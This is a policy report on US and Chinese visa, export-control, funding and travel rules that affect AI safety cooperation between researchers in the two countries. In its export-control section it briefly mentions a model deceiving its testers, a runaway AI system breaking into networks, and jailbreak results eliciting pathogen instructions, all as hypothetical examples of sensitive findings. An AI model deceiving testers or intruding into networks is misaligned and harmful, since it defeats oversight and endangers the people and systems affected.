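### The 2025 threat to revoke visas

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". AI is an obvious candidate for such a field. The policy went well beyond Proclamation 10043 because it could reach undergraduates and people already in the country.

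Trump soon signalled the opposite by promising visas for 600,000 Chinese students, according to Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US*. That is more than twice as many as were enrolled. It is unclear how many visas the State Department revoked under Rubio's policy, but the enrolment figures rule out mass revocations. The number of Chinese students fell by 4.3% in 2025–26, about as much as it had the year before.

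The announcement may have done more to deter new applicants. Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) reports a calculation by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. From May to August 2025, consulates issued 46% fewer F-1 visas to Chinese applicants than in the same months of 2017. That comparison spans eight years and a pandemic, so most of the fall could have come before Rubio's announcement. Visas for Indian applicants fell even further, by 60%, though no similar policy targeted them. Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026) adds that the worldwide refusal rate reached its highest level in a decade, which suggests tighter screening of all applicants.

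### The four-year limit

In July 2026 DHS published a rule to replace duration of status with a fixed stay of no more than four years. Students who needed longer would have had to ask the immigration service for an extension. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, pointed out that a typical doctorate takes at least six years, according to The Indian Express' *US judge defers new visa rules, calls DHS rationale ‘absurd’*. Most doctoral students would therefore have needed an extension in the middle of their research. The rule also restricted transfers between universities and changes of subject.

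DHS called duration of status a "loophole" that let people remain indefinitely without routine oversight, according to *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule discriminatory and reserved the right to retaliate. The four-year limit applied to students of every nationality, but the rule singled out Chinese journalists, allowing them to stay for up to 90 days at a time, compared with 240 for most other foreign journalists. For *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, Chen (2026) spoke to a Chinese student who had planned to do a computer science doctorate in the United States and now faced a dilemma.

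Judge F. Dennis Saylor blocked the four-year limit on student visa stays on 14 September, the day before it was due to begin, and struck it down on 16 November. He found that DHS had exceeded its authority and had failed to consider less burdensome options. He thought the national security argument bordered on the absurd, since it rested on a few examples that the rule would not have prevented. Saylor warned that officials with complete discretion over extensions could punish people "whose viewpoints or research are disfavored", according to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS’ 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge*. DHS can still appeal, so a student starting a doctorate now cannot be sure of finishing it under the same rules.

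### Student numbers in both directions

Chinese enrolment in the United States was 31% lower in 2025–26 than in 2018–19. The table shows the latest numbers of students and recent graduates, with the change from the previous year in brackets. The figures come from *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026) and *India remains top source of international students in US, but numbers drop* (Hindustan Times). The totals include a few students not working towards a degree.

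| 2025–26 | From China | From India | All foreign students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 114,043 (−5.1%) | 116,609 (−34.4%) | 423,078 (−13.4%) |
| Undergraduates | 74,594 (−5.5%) | 39,711 (−1.1%) | 356,165 (−0.3%) |
| On practical training | 61,545 (−1%) | 182,201 (+26.8%) | 335,785 (+14.1%) |
| Total | 254,458 (−4.3%) | 339,435 (−6.5%) | 1,146,163 (−2.7%) |

Proclamation 10043 was probably not the main cause of the decline in Chinese students. It exempts undergraduates, yet their numbers fell slightly faster than those of graduate students. The difference is clearer over the longer term. By 2024–25, Chinese undergraduate numbers were 47% below their peak, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese student enrollment in US falls for fifth year*, while the total number of Chinese students was only 28% below its 2018/19 level. The proclamation could hardly have caused declines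 on this scale, because it leads to only about 1,100 refusals a year. That is roughly 1% of the Chinese graduate students now in the country, or about 5% over a five-year doctorate.

Cost is a better explanation for undergraduates than for doctoral students, because undergraduates' families usually pay full fees, while most doctoral students receive a stipend. Safety fears and improving Chinese universities probably matter too. Among American colleges with falling foreign enrolment, 88% blamed the visa process, 70% travel restrictions, 60% competition from other countries and 45% cost. But the colleges were answering about students of all nationalities, and they may not know why someone in China never applied, so these figures cannot show how much of the Chinese decline each cause explains.

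The next figures will probably be worse. In a survey of 809 colleges in autumn 2026, the numbers of new foreign students and foreign graduate students each fell by 15%. AI research may suffer less than these figures suggest, because the fall in graduate numbers in 2025–26 came from master's courses, which lost 22% of their foreign students, while the number of foreign doctoral students rose by 3%.

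The number of Americans studying in China for credit fell from 11,639 in 2018/19 to 469 in 2022/23, according to the Institute of International Education. China reopened its borders during 2022/23, so the number today is probably higher. US visa rules have little to do with the decline, since they do not stop Americans from leaving. But the decline makes the network even more dependent on Chinese students getting US visas.

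### Did leading AI researchers stay?

Total enrolment is a poor guide to the small group of people who do the most advanced AI research. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed some of them in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They used a sample from a 2020 study by the Paulson Institute. The institute had picked 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI, and recorded where their 675 authors had studied and worked. Of these researchers, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang used LinkedIn and personal websites to find out where those 100 were in 2025.

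Of the 100 Chinese researchers in the sample, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone means the true share still at American institutions could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Historically, around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term, so there is no sign of a mass departure, even though these people had lived through years of visa delays, high-profile prosecutions and a pandemic.

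The study classifies people by where their institution is headquartered. Someone at an American company's Beijing laboratory would therefore seem to count as having stayed, so the figure of 87 could be too high as a measure of how many live in the United States.

The ten who went to Chinese institutions were unusually prominent. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. In a crisis, a few contacts like Yang, who now run Chinese laboratories, may be more useful than many who stayed.

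All 100 people in the Carnegie study were at American institutions by 2019, before Proclamation 10043, so the study leaves out anyone the proclamation stopped from starting a degree and anyone who decided not to apply. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more of the best Chinese students now stay in China. The Paulson Institute repeated its study for NeurIPS 2022 but did not publish the share of Chinese-origin authors who had remained in China.

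The share of leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who are in China can be roughly estimated. In 2019, researchers with Chinese first degrees made up 29% of the authors, and 11% of the authors worked or studied at Chinese institutions. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution had a Chinese degree, about 11/29 = 38% of the Chinese-origin authors were in China, which is close to the actual figure of 37%. By 2022, Chinese-origin researchers were nearly half of the authors and Chinese institutions had 28%, so the same method gives a share of at least 28/50 = 56%. If that is about right, the majority of leading Chinese AI researchers were in America in 2019 and in China three years later.

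Visa rules may account for only a small part of that shift. The pandemic closed borders during those years, and researchers could increasingly work on the most advanced models at Chinese companies and universities without moving abroad.

### Conferences and workshops

Most scientists who visit the United States for a conference use a B-1 business visa. Proclamation 10043 covers only F and J visas, so someone it bars from an American doctoral program may still be able to attend a workshop. But visiting scholars usually use J visas too, so the proclamation can block a Chinese AI safety researcher from spending a few months at an American university.

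Delays disrupt short visits more than degrees. A student may be able to start a term late, but someone whose security check takes three months cannot attend a workshop in six weeks. People who attend several meetings a year could also face several Mantis checks, so regular participants in dialogues would be the worst affected, even though officials have already screened them most often.

The US has cancelled some visitors' existing visas. Jane Perlez reported in the New York Times in April 2019 that the US had cancelled or reviewed the visas of as many as 30 Chinese professors and policy experts in the past year, according to Chinese academics and their American counterparts. The FBI suspected some Chinese scholars of links to China's intelligence services. Zhu Feng, an international relations professor at Nanjing University, lost his visa after agents stopped him at Los Angeles airport in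 January 2018. Wu Baiyi, who ran an institute of American studies in Beijing, lost his after attending an event at the Carter Center in Atlanta.

These men studied foreign policy, so their cases do not show how often AI researchers have the same trouble. But experts on the United States are the kind of people who join Track 2 dialogues. The suspicion also has some basis, because the Chinese state can ask its scholars to report on what they hear. Organisers can avoid American visas by meeting online or in another country, though Chinese participants may still need permission from home to travel. A meeting in Singapore, however, cannot include a visit to an American AI laboratory, where a Chinese researcher could meet the engineers who would have to explain a failing model.

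## What do US export controls and funding rules forbid researchers to do together?

US export controls limit what technical information Americans may give to foreigners, even inside the United States, so engineers at an American AI laboratory could not legally show a Chinese visitor everything. Funding rules are looser. They mostly allow collaboration, but they let the government withhold money from researchers or universities that work with partners it disapproves of. Most joint research on AI safety is legal under both sets of rules. The hardest cases involve findings too sensitive to publish, which may be the ones the two countries most need to share in an emergency.

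### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department controls goods with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover chips, machines, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Whether an American needs a licence depends on what they are sending, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will use it for. The department keeps a list of controlled items, and anything that falls under the regulations but is not on the list is called EAR99. Americans can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on a blacklist or works on weapons.

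If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in the same office, US law treats the explanation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines the destination country, and the rule does not apply to US permanent residents. A Chinese professor with a green card may therefore read a controlled document that she cannot legally show to a Chinese doctoral student who lacks one.

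In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, for letting a Chinese and an Iranian student work with data from an Air Force drone project. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. His case fell under the State Department's stricter rules for military technology, which have their own requirements for open research, according to Stony Brook University's staff guide, *Fundamental Research*. Few AI safety researchers handle anything comparable. In AI, the controls concentrate on advanced chips and the know-how for making them, and there is no general control on machine-learning methods.

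### Research meant for publication

The fundamental research exclusion puts most university science outside the EAR. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines fundamental research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The results are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them. The research still qualifies if no journal accepts it, according to *Deemed Exports FAQs*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls. Researchers may also send a foreign co-author a draft, dataset or algorithm if they intend it to become public once a journal accepts it.

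The policy goes back to a directive that Ronald Reagan signed in 1985, when American officials were worried about Soviet scientists acquiring American technology. Under the directive, the government should classify research that is too sensitive to share and leave the rest open.

The exclusion covers a project's results, but not everything used to produce them. A professor who uses a chipmaker's confidential design files may still need a licence before showing them to a Chinese student, even if the student's results will be public. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre in California, warns its staff that the exclusion applies only to technical data, so taking a server full of advanced chips to Beijing is still an export. Researchers also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of their team, so a sponsor who insists on a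 team without Chinese citizens can bring the project's results under export control.

Private meetings are less protected than public ones. Information that speakers distribute freely at a conference open to the interested public is exempt, but Track 2 dialogues are usually by invitation. A participant describing an unpublished technique there would have to rely on the fundamental research exclusion, or on the technique being EAR99. General discussion of risks and policy is not "technology", so nearly everything said at these meetings is probably legal. But participants who are unsure what the rules allow have good reason to stay vague, and vague conversation does little to build the technical knowledge that a useful contact needs.

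### The Entity List and the SDN list

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations. To add one, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or might do so. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list indefinitely.

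The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, to the list on 25 March 2025. The bureau said BAAI had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, and had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. Americans now need a licence to send BAAI anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including EAR99 items, and the Commerce Department reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

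BAAI called the decision unjustified, saying that its research is public and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, in the state-run China Daily). The notice does not include the evidence behind the accusation, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. Both accounts could be true, because an institute can publish openly, attend safety dialogues and also build models for the military.

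Besides BAAI, the list includes several companies belonging to Zhipu, the Chinese AI developer that makes the GLM models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added them in January 2025. An American trying to find out why a GLM model was misbehaving would want to talk to engineers at a listed company.

The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDN list, is much stricter than the Entity List. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person or organisation, and may have almost no dealings with them. In January 2025 the Treasury listed Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, for its role in a hacking campaign against American targets. An American may organise a workshop with BAAI or pay one of its researchers to give a talk, because the Entity List restricts exports rather than all dealings. Doing the same with Integrity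 Technology Group would generally be illegal without the Treasury's permission. Sanctions law exempts existing works, but helping an SDN to write or substantially improve a new paper may not be exempt. Conference organisers have struggled with these distinctions, as a sanctions dispute at NeurIPS showed.

### Are AI model weights controlled?

In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on some AI models' weights for the first time, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The control covered certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but not open-weight models, which anyone can download. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis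 & Rosenberg notes that closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, even if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But the Commerce Department told GAO, Congress's auditing agency, that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department formally repealed it. For about eighteen months, a university lawyer checking the regulations would therefore have found a licence requirement for some model weights, even though the government had said it would not enforce it.

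The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Two law firm publications, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), confirm that the repeal removed 4E091, the entry for model weights. So no export control currently applies specifically to AI model weights. Closed weights are probably still subject to the EAR as EAR99 items because their developers have not published them. This matters little for most Chinese recipients but a great deal for BAAI.

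### One collaboration, worked through the rules

The table shows what US export law requires when an American professor and a Chinese colleague want to work together on safety tests. It covers a colleague at a Chinese university that has no military ties and is not on a blacklist, and shows what changes if the colleague works at BAAI.

| What they want to share | Colleague at an unlisted university | Colleague at BAAI |
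|---|---|---|
| A paper on safety tests, including drafts | Free | Free |
| Unpublished results that they intend to publish | Free | Free |
| Confidential results on a closed model | Usually free; licence if they contain controlled technology | Licence, normally refused, if the results count as technology |
| Open weights | Free | Free |
| Closed weights | Probably free of export licences, but the owner must agree | Licence, normally refused |

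US researchers can co-write a paper with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) without a license, even though it is on the Entity List. The list's license requirement covers only items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and research meant for publication is not subject to them. The researchers would still need a license to send BAAI a computer to run the experiments on.

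Whether the two researchers can share unpublished test results on a closed model depends largely on why the results are unpublished. If they haven't finished writing, they can exchange the results freely. But outside testers often get special access to a closed model by signing a contract with its developer. The work still qualifies for the fundamental research exclusion if a developer that sponsors it reviews the draft only to remove its own confidential information. It no longer qualifies if the developer can stop the professor from publishing unfavourable findings. The contract may also forbid sharing the results with anyone, even if export law allows it.

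The professor might also withhold a dangerous result, such as a way to make the model give instructions for growing a pathogen. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information from fundamental research becomes subject to the EAR once the researcher decides to keep it restricted. Withholding the result can therefore create a legal problem that publishing it would have avoided. Sharing it with an unlisted colleague often won't require a licence, because much of the information will be EAR99. But details about producing a pathogen or breaking into computers may be on the control list, and then the professor needs a licence.

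It is unclear which confidential results count as technology. The fact that a model deceived its testers in 12% of trials probably doesn't, since nobody needs it to develop, produce or use anything. A full description of how to trigger the behaviour might. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote much of the relevant text in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), before large language models existed, and the definitions unsurprisingly fit these cases badly.

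One existing exception could help in an AI emergency. The control on hacking tools leaves out information that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, so an American engineer could probably tell a Chinese network operator how a runaway AI system was getting into the network. The exception would probably not help if the recipient was BAAI, because the information would still be subject to the EAR even though it was no longer on the control list.

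Sharing open weights is simple because posting them online for everyone counts as publication. Closed weights are trade secrets, and few professors will ever have a copy. Company secrecy is now a bigger obstacle than export law to sharing closed weights with an unlisted Chinese university.

The professor could instead let the colleague test the model remotely, without handing over the weights. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that Commerce has long advised that providing computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Ordinary safety tests on an existing model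 need far fewer chips. Remote access looks like the easiest legal way to let a Chinese colleague examine a closed American model, but the developer would have to agree, and leading American companies do not offer their models in China.

A Chinese researcher may now need permission to send model weights to a US colleague. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft that China's commerce and science ministries released on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to China's export control list, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. While the draft is under discussion, exporters must register any sale or licensing of these technologies abroad and any transfer of control over them to a foreign entity. The commerce ministry can extend the requirement to other cases. It isn't clear whether lending a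 colleague a copy for testing would count as licensing. A joint test of a Chinese model could therefore need Chinese approval even if US law allows it.

If the colleague works at BAAI, the professor needs a licence to share anything confidential with them privately. Commerce will presumably refuse it, and even a successful application would normally take weeks. Without a licence, the professor can either publish the finding, which lets BAAI read it along with everyone else, or keep it from BAAI. If the finding is dangerous, publishing it is the worst of these options. The security argument for the rule is that Commerce cannot control what BAAI does with information once it receives it, and that a description of how a model fails may also help someone build a better weapon.

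The restriction applies in only one direction. The Entity List does not stop BAAI from sending information to Americans, or Americans from listening and asking questions. In an emergency, a BAAI engineer could explain what the institute's model was doing, but an American could not reply with confidential technology from an American laboratory. Such a one-sided conversation would probably be hard to sustain.

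Since 2022 a narrow Commerce exception has let Americans share EAR99 technology with listed organisations while drafting a technical standard they mean to publish. A joint standard for safety testing might therefore allow exchanges that an ordinary research project would not. The rules are harder to apply when a colleague has two employers. If a researcher works at both BAAI and Peking University, the American has to judge which of them will receive the information, and the safe assumption is that both will.

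### Conditions on research money

The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has renewed since 2011, is the oldest of the main funding restrictions on China. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless Congress authorises the activity or the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it poses no security risk. NASA extends the ban to university work funded by its grants and treats Chinese universities as covered, which is why Anming Hu's post in Beijing mattered to prosecutors. A professor with a NASA grant can still use other money to work with Chinese partners.

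Few AI safety projects depend on NASA, but the White House science office is an obvious participant in technical talks about AI. In 2011 Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 to host Chinese officials. The Justice Department had advised that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from using the office for diplomacy. Neither side settled the question, so officials can argue that they may join such talks, but Congress may not accept the argument.

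The disclosure rules used in the China Initiative's cases against professors apply to many other researchers too. Since the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, applicants for federal research money must also certify that they do not belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, a category that covers many Chinese recruitment schemes. Universities must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. None of these rules prohibits joint papers, and the 2022 law expressly protects publishing and open international exchange.

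Some states have gone further. Florida's 2023 law restricts public universities from accepting grants from or partnering with institutions in seven "countries of concern", including China. ChinaFile's *New Security Measures Curtailing the Study of China Alarm Educators* (2024) reports that the law left universities unsure whether they could still recruit Chinese graduate students, and that some held back offers while they waited for an answer. Two Chinese students and a professor sued over the law in 2024. Texas, Louisiana, Ohio and Montana have pursued similar legislation. Researchers at public universities in these states may face limits that don't apply to their colleagues at private ones.

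### The Section 1286 list and the 2026 audits

The Pentagon keeps its own blacklist for research partnerships, named after Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law. It covers 130 foreign organisations, mostly Chinese, including Fudan University and other leading civilian universities. An American scientist may still publish with someone at Fudan, but the Pentagon can count the relationship against the scientist's university when awarding research money.

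In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, reportedly including Harvard, MIT and Cornell, to audit their foreign research ties or risk losing federal funding. On 19 October it announced that all 30 had finished their first audits, which had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* notes that the department gave no further details, so it is unclear how many of these actions ended active research or whether any involved AI.

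National Herald's *US tightens China restrictions on visas, genomics firms and campus centres* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of 80 new "propaganda cells" at 30 universities, which he presented as successors to the Confucius Institutes, Chinese-funded language and culture centres. These may be the same 80 cases as the terminations, since it would be odd for the numbers to match otherwise. If so, some of the terminated cases may have had little to do with laboratories. Either way, the number of terminations is weak evidence of how many threats to research there were.

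The best-documented case is Virginia Tech's joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University, an electronics and communications university in Xi'an that began as a military radio school. Virginia Tech had already decided in 2025 to close the programme and stopped admitting students, but those enrolled could have continued until 2029. It told the Pentagon that the programme would now end after the current academic year, so the audit brought the closure forward by about two years. It is unclear what will happen to the remaining students.

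The Pentagon had also flagged Virginia Tech's ties to Shandong University, which was not blacklisted until July 2026. Virginia Tech replied that active collaboration had stopped in 2019 and that recent joint papers came from earlier work. Papers can appear years after a partnership ends, so auditors who search for shared authorship will find some relationships that are already over. Scientists also cannot know whether a lawful partner will be blacklisted by the time their paper comes out.

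A Pentagon official asked Southern Illinois University Carbondale to review nine ties to China. The university first saw no need to cut any of them, but later ended its agreement with Shenyang Aerospace University, a recent addition to the blacklist, because the Pentagon insisted. The security case is easy to see for a partner that trains aircraft engineers, but less obvious for Drake University's joint degree with Qingdao University. Drake, which is in Iowa, reported that the government had raised concerns about the degree, even though it said Qingdao was not on the list.

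Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, defended the audits, saying taxpayers should not fund universities whose partnerships endanger American troops or the country's technological edge. That is a reasonable condition for defence money, and the Pentagon does not need to prove a crime before deciding whom to fund. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, had accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising academic exchange. He said the restrictions would also hurt American researchers and called on the United States to drop its "Cold War mentality". After Hegseth's announcement, China's foreign ministry rejected what it called smears against the Confucius Institutes.

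### The narrower science agreement

The 1979 science and technology agreement offers little protection against these rules because it has always been subject to each country's laws. The two governments signed a narrower version on 13 December 2024. American officials said it covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The new version adds protections for researchers' safety, requirements to share data on equal terms, and a way to resolve disputes.

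An official joint project to study how AI models fail could therefore face objections from the start, because it is hard to study a model's weaknesses without learning something about how to improve it. But the agreement governs cooperation between government agencies, and university researchers do not need it to write a paper together. Removing AI from its scope probably matters more for future official projects than for existing AI safety contacts.

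### Why universities do more than the law requires

NASA was an early example of an institution being more cautious than the law required. In 2013 managers at one of its research centres cited the Wolf Amendment when they barred Chinese citizens from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Several astronomers announced a boycott. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, then wrote to NASA that it restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and did not require a ban on individuals. NASA reversed the decision.

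The Florida universities that held back offers made a similar choice, since they stopped recruiting before anyone told them to. In the Southern Illinois and Drake cases, however, the pressure came from the government. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish a university's own caution from government pressure, because a university may end a partnership when it expects the Pentagon to object. These cases show that universities sometimes go beyond what the law requires, but they are too few to show how often. Xie and colleagues' survey found a steep fall in universities' encouragement of work with China, which suggests that the caution is widespread.

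Universities have a financial reason to be careful. Suppose an American university receives $100 million a year in defence research money and $200,000 a year from a partnership with a Chinese university. If keeping the partnership raises the annual chance of losing all the defence money by more than 0.2 percentage points, the university is better off ending it. Nobody can estimate such a small risk with confidence, so an administrator who ends the partnership will rarely appear to have made a mistake.

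Export law adds to the pressure on universities to avoid contact. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. Checking each exchange takes time from lawyers and export control staff, while refusing all contact with a listed institution takes almost no work. The benefits of contact, such as a relationship between researchers that might help calm a future AI emergency, go mostly to people outside the university.

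Some of this extra caution is justified because blacklists lag behind events. A university that asked no questions about Shenyang Aerospace until it appeared on the Section 1286 list would have acted too late. But a university that treats every listed organisation as forbidden will also turn down legal work. An open safety workshop with BAAI needs no export licence as long as nobody shares controlled or confidential technology, yet a university lawyer who finds BAAI on the Entity List has little to gain by approving the workshop.

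## How does China control its researchers' travel and foreign contacts?

Chinese researchers may need permission from China to attend a workshop in the United States, even if an American university has approved the event and they have visas. Most Chinese passport holders can leave the country without such permission. The controls have long covered senior state employees and people with access to state secrets, and by 2026 they reportedly also covered leading figures at private AI companies. China has published some of these rules as law, but others are known only from journalists' anonymous sources.

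### Passport custody and trip approval

Many Chinese employers control travel by keeping their employees' passports. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that academics, other public employees and executives of state-owned companies have faced this for years. An employee who wants to travel must ask for the passport back, so the employer learns about each trip and can refuse. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds that Beijing has long restricted travel by people it considers important, from prominent university researchers to nuclear scientists.

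Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish these workplace rules from exit bans, which are orders by Chinese authorities that stop a named person from leaving China. An employee who travels without approval, or fails to return a passport to the employer, has generally broken an internal rule. Border officers can enforce an exit ban only after a competent authority has imposed it and notified them. An employer's approval does not protect anyone from an exit ban. But if a university is holding a professor's passport, the workplace rule has much the same effect as an exit ban.

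China's leading universities are mostly state-owned, and their researchers are used to asking permission to travel. Procedures vary, but a professor who wants to attend a foreign conference typically submits the invitation, an itinerary and details of who will pay, and the university decides whether to approve the trip. Further rules on private trips and passports apply to "public officials". Song and Guan write that this status depends on a person's duties rather than the type of employer, so a dean is probably more likely to have it than a postdoctoral researcher.

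People who handle state secrets face stricter limits. Under China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, last revised in 2024, they need official approval to go abroad. The authorities must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security. These limits continue for a set period after the person leaves the job, so an AI researcher who joins a secret military project may have to give up foreign conferences during the project and for some time afterward.

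Since September 2026, immigration officers have also had explicit powers to ask travellers why they are going abroad and to demand supporting documents and electronic data. According to Sinocism's translation of the new rules, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy and must cooperate with checks. Chinese officials might therefore contact an American who invites a Chinese colleague to a safety workshop, and a careless letter could cause the colleague trouble at the airport.

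### How the controls reached private AI companies

The measures affecting private AI companies rest on evidence of very different quality.

| Date | Measure | People affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI researchers and executives | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Probably March 2025 | Passport custody | Some DeepSeek staff | Secondhand press accounts |
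| March 2026 | Exit bans | Two founders of Manus | Press reports, unnamed sources |
| Reported May 2026 | Prior approval of trips | Selected people at private AI companies | Press report, unnamed sources |
| 1 July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad | Companies with export-banned technology | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology transfer rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
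| Reported September 2026 | Prior approval of relatives' trips | Families of some AI and chip executives | Press report, unnamed sources |

According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned people in 2025 against visiting the United States but did not forbid it. Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters in Zhejiang. *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, says the advice also covered US allies. If so, moving a meeting from San Francisco to London would not have made it much easier to attend.

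Accounts of what happened at DeepSeek are less consistent. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the start of the controls to 2026, but also says that staff began surrendering their passports in March, shortly after the company released its R1 model. R1 came out in January 2025, so this was probably March 2025. The same article cites Bloomberg as reporting that AI researchers more widely were handing their passports to their employers. Bloomberg's own report describes prior approval of trips and mentions companies holding passports only where they are state-owned, so it is not evidence that the practice has spread beyond DeepSeek, though it may have.

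Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese agencies had begun requiring selected people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The agencies were choosing founders, researchers and executives by how important they were to the country, not just by seniority or employer. Previously, some AI engineers at private companies had to report their trips but did not necessarily need approval. It is unclear how many people now need approval or how long it takes. A dialogue that sends out invitations months ahead can probably cope with the delay, but approval may take too long for a meeting called at short notice after an accident.

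Bloomberg then reported on 28 September that the approval rule now covered some families. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must get Beijing's approval even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said this was the first extension to families that he knew of. But Bloomberg also reported that the families of nuclear scientists and others under the older restrictions had faced similar limits, so the new part is probably the extension to families of private-sector employees.

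Bloomberg did not report why Beijing included relatives. The rule may be meant to prevent emigration, since families affect where engineers are willing to live. HK01, citing Reuters, reported that in 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 leading engineers in China transfers to Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Many of the senior engineers moved instead to Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. A researcher whose spouse cannot easily leave China also has a strong reason to return from a conference and to be careful about what they say there. That could lead officials to approve more trips, but it would make the conversations less frank.

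These reports deserve some caution because they rely on anonymous sources and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. But they are plausible, since Beijing would only be extending to private companies what it has long done to state employees.

### The exit bans on Manus's founders

The best-documented exit bans in Chinese AI arose from a business deal. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to three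 people who spoke to the Financial Times. The authorities had not charged either man with a crime.

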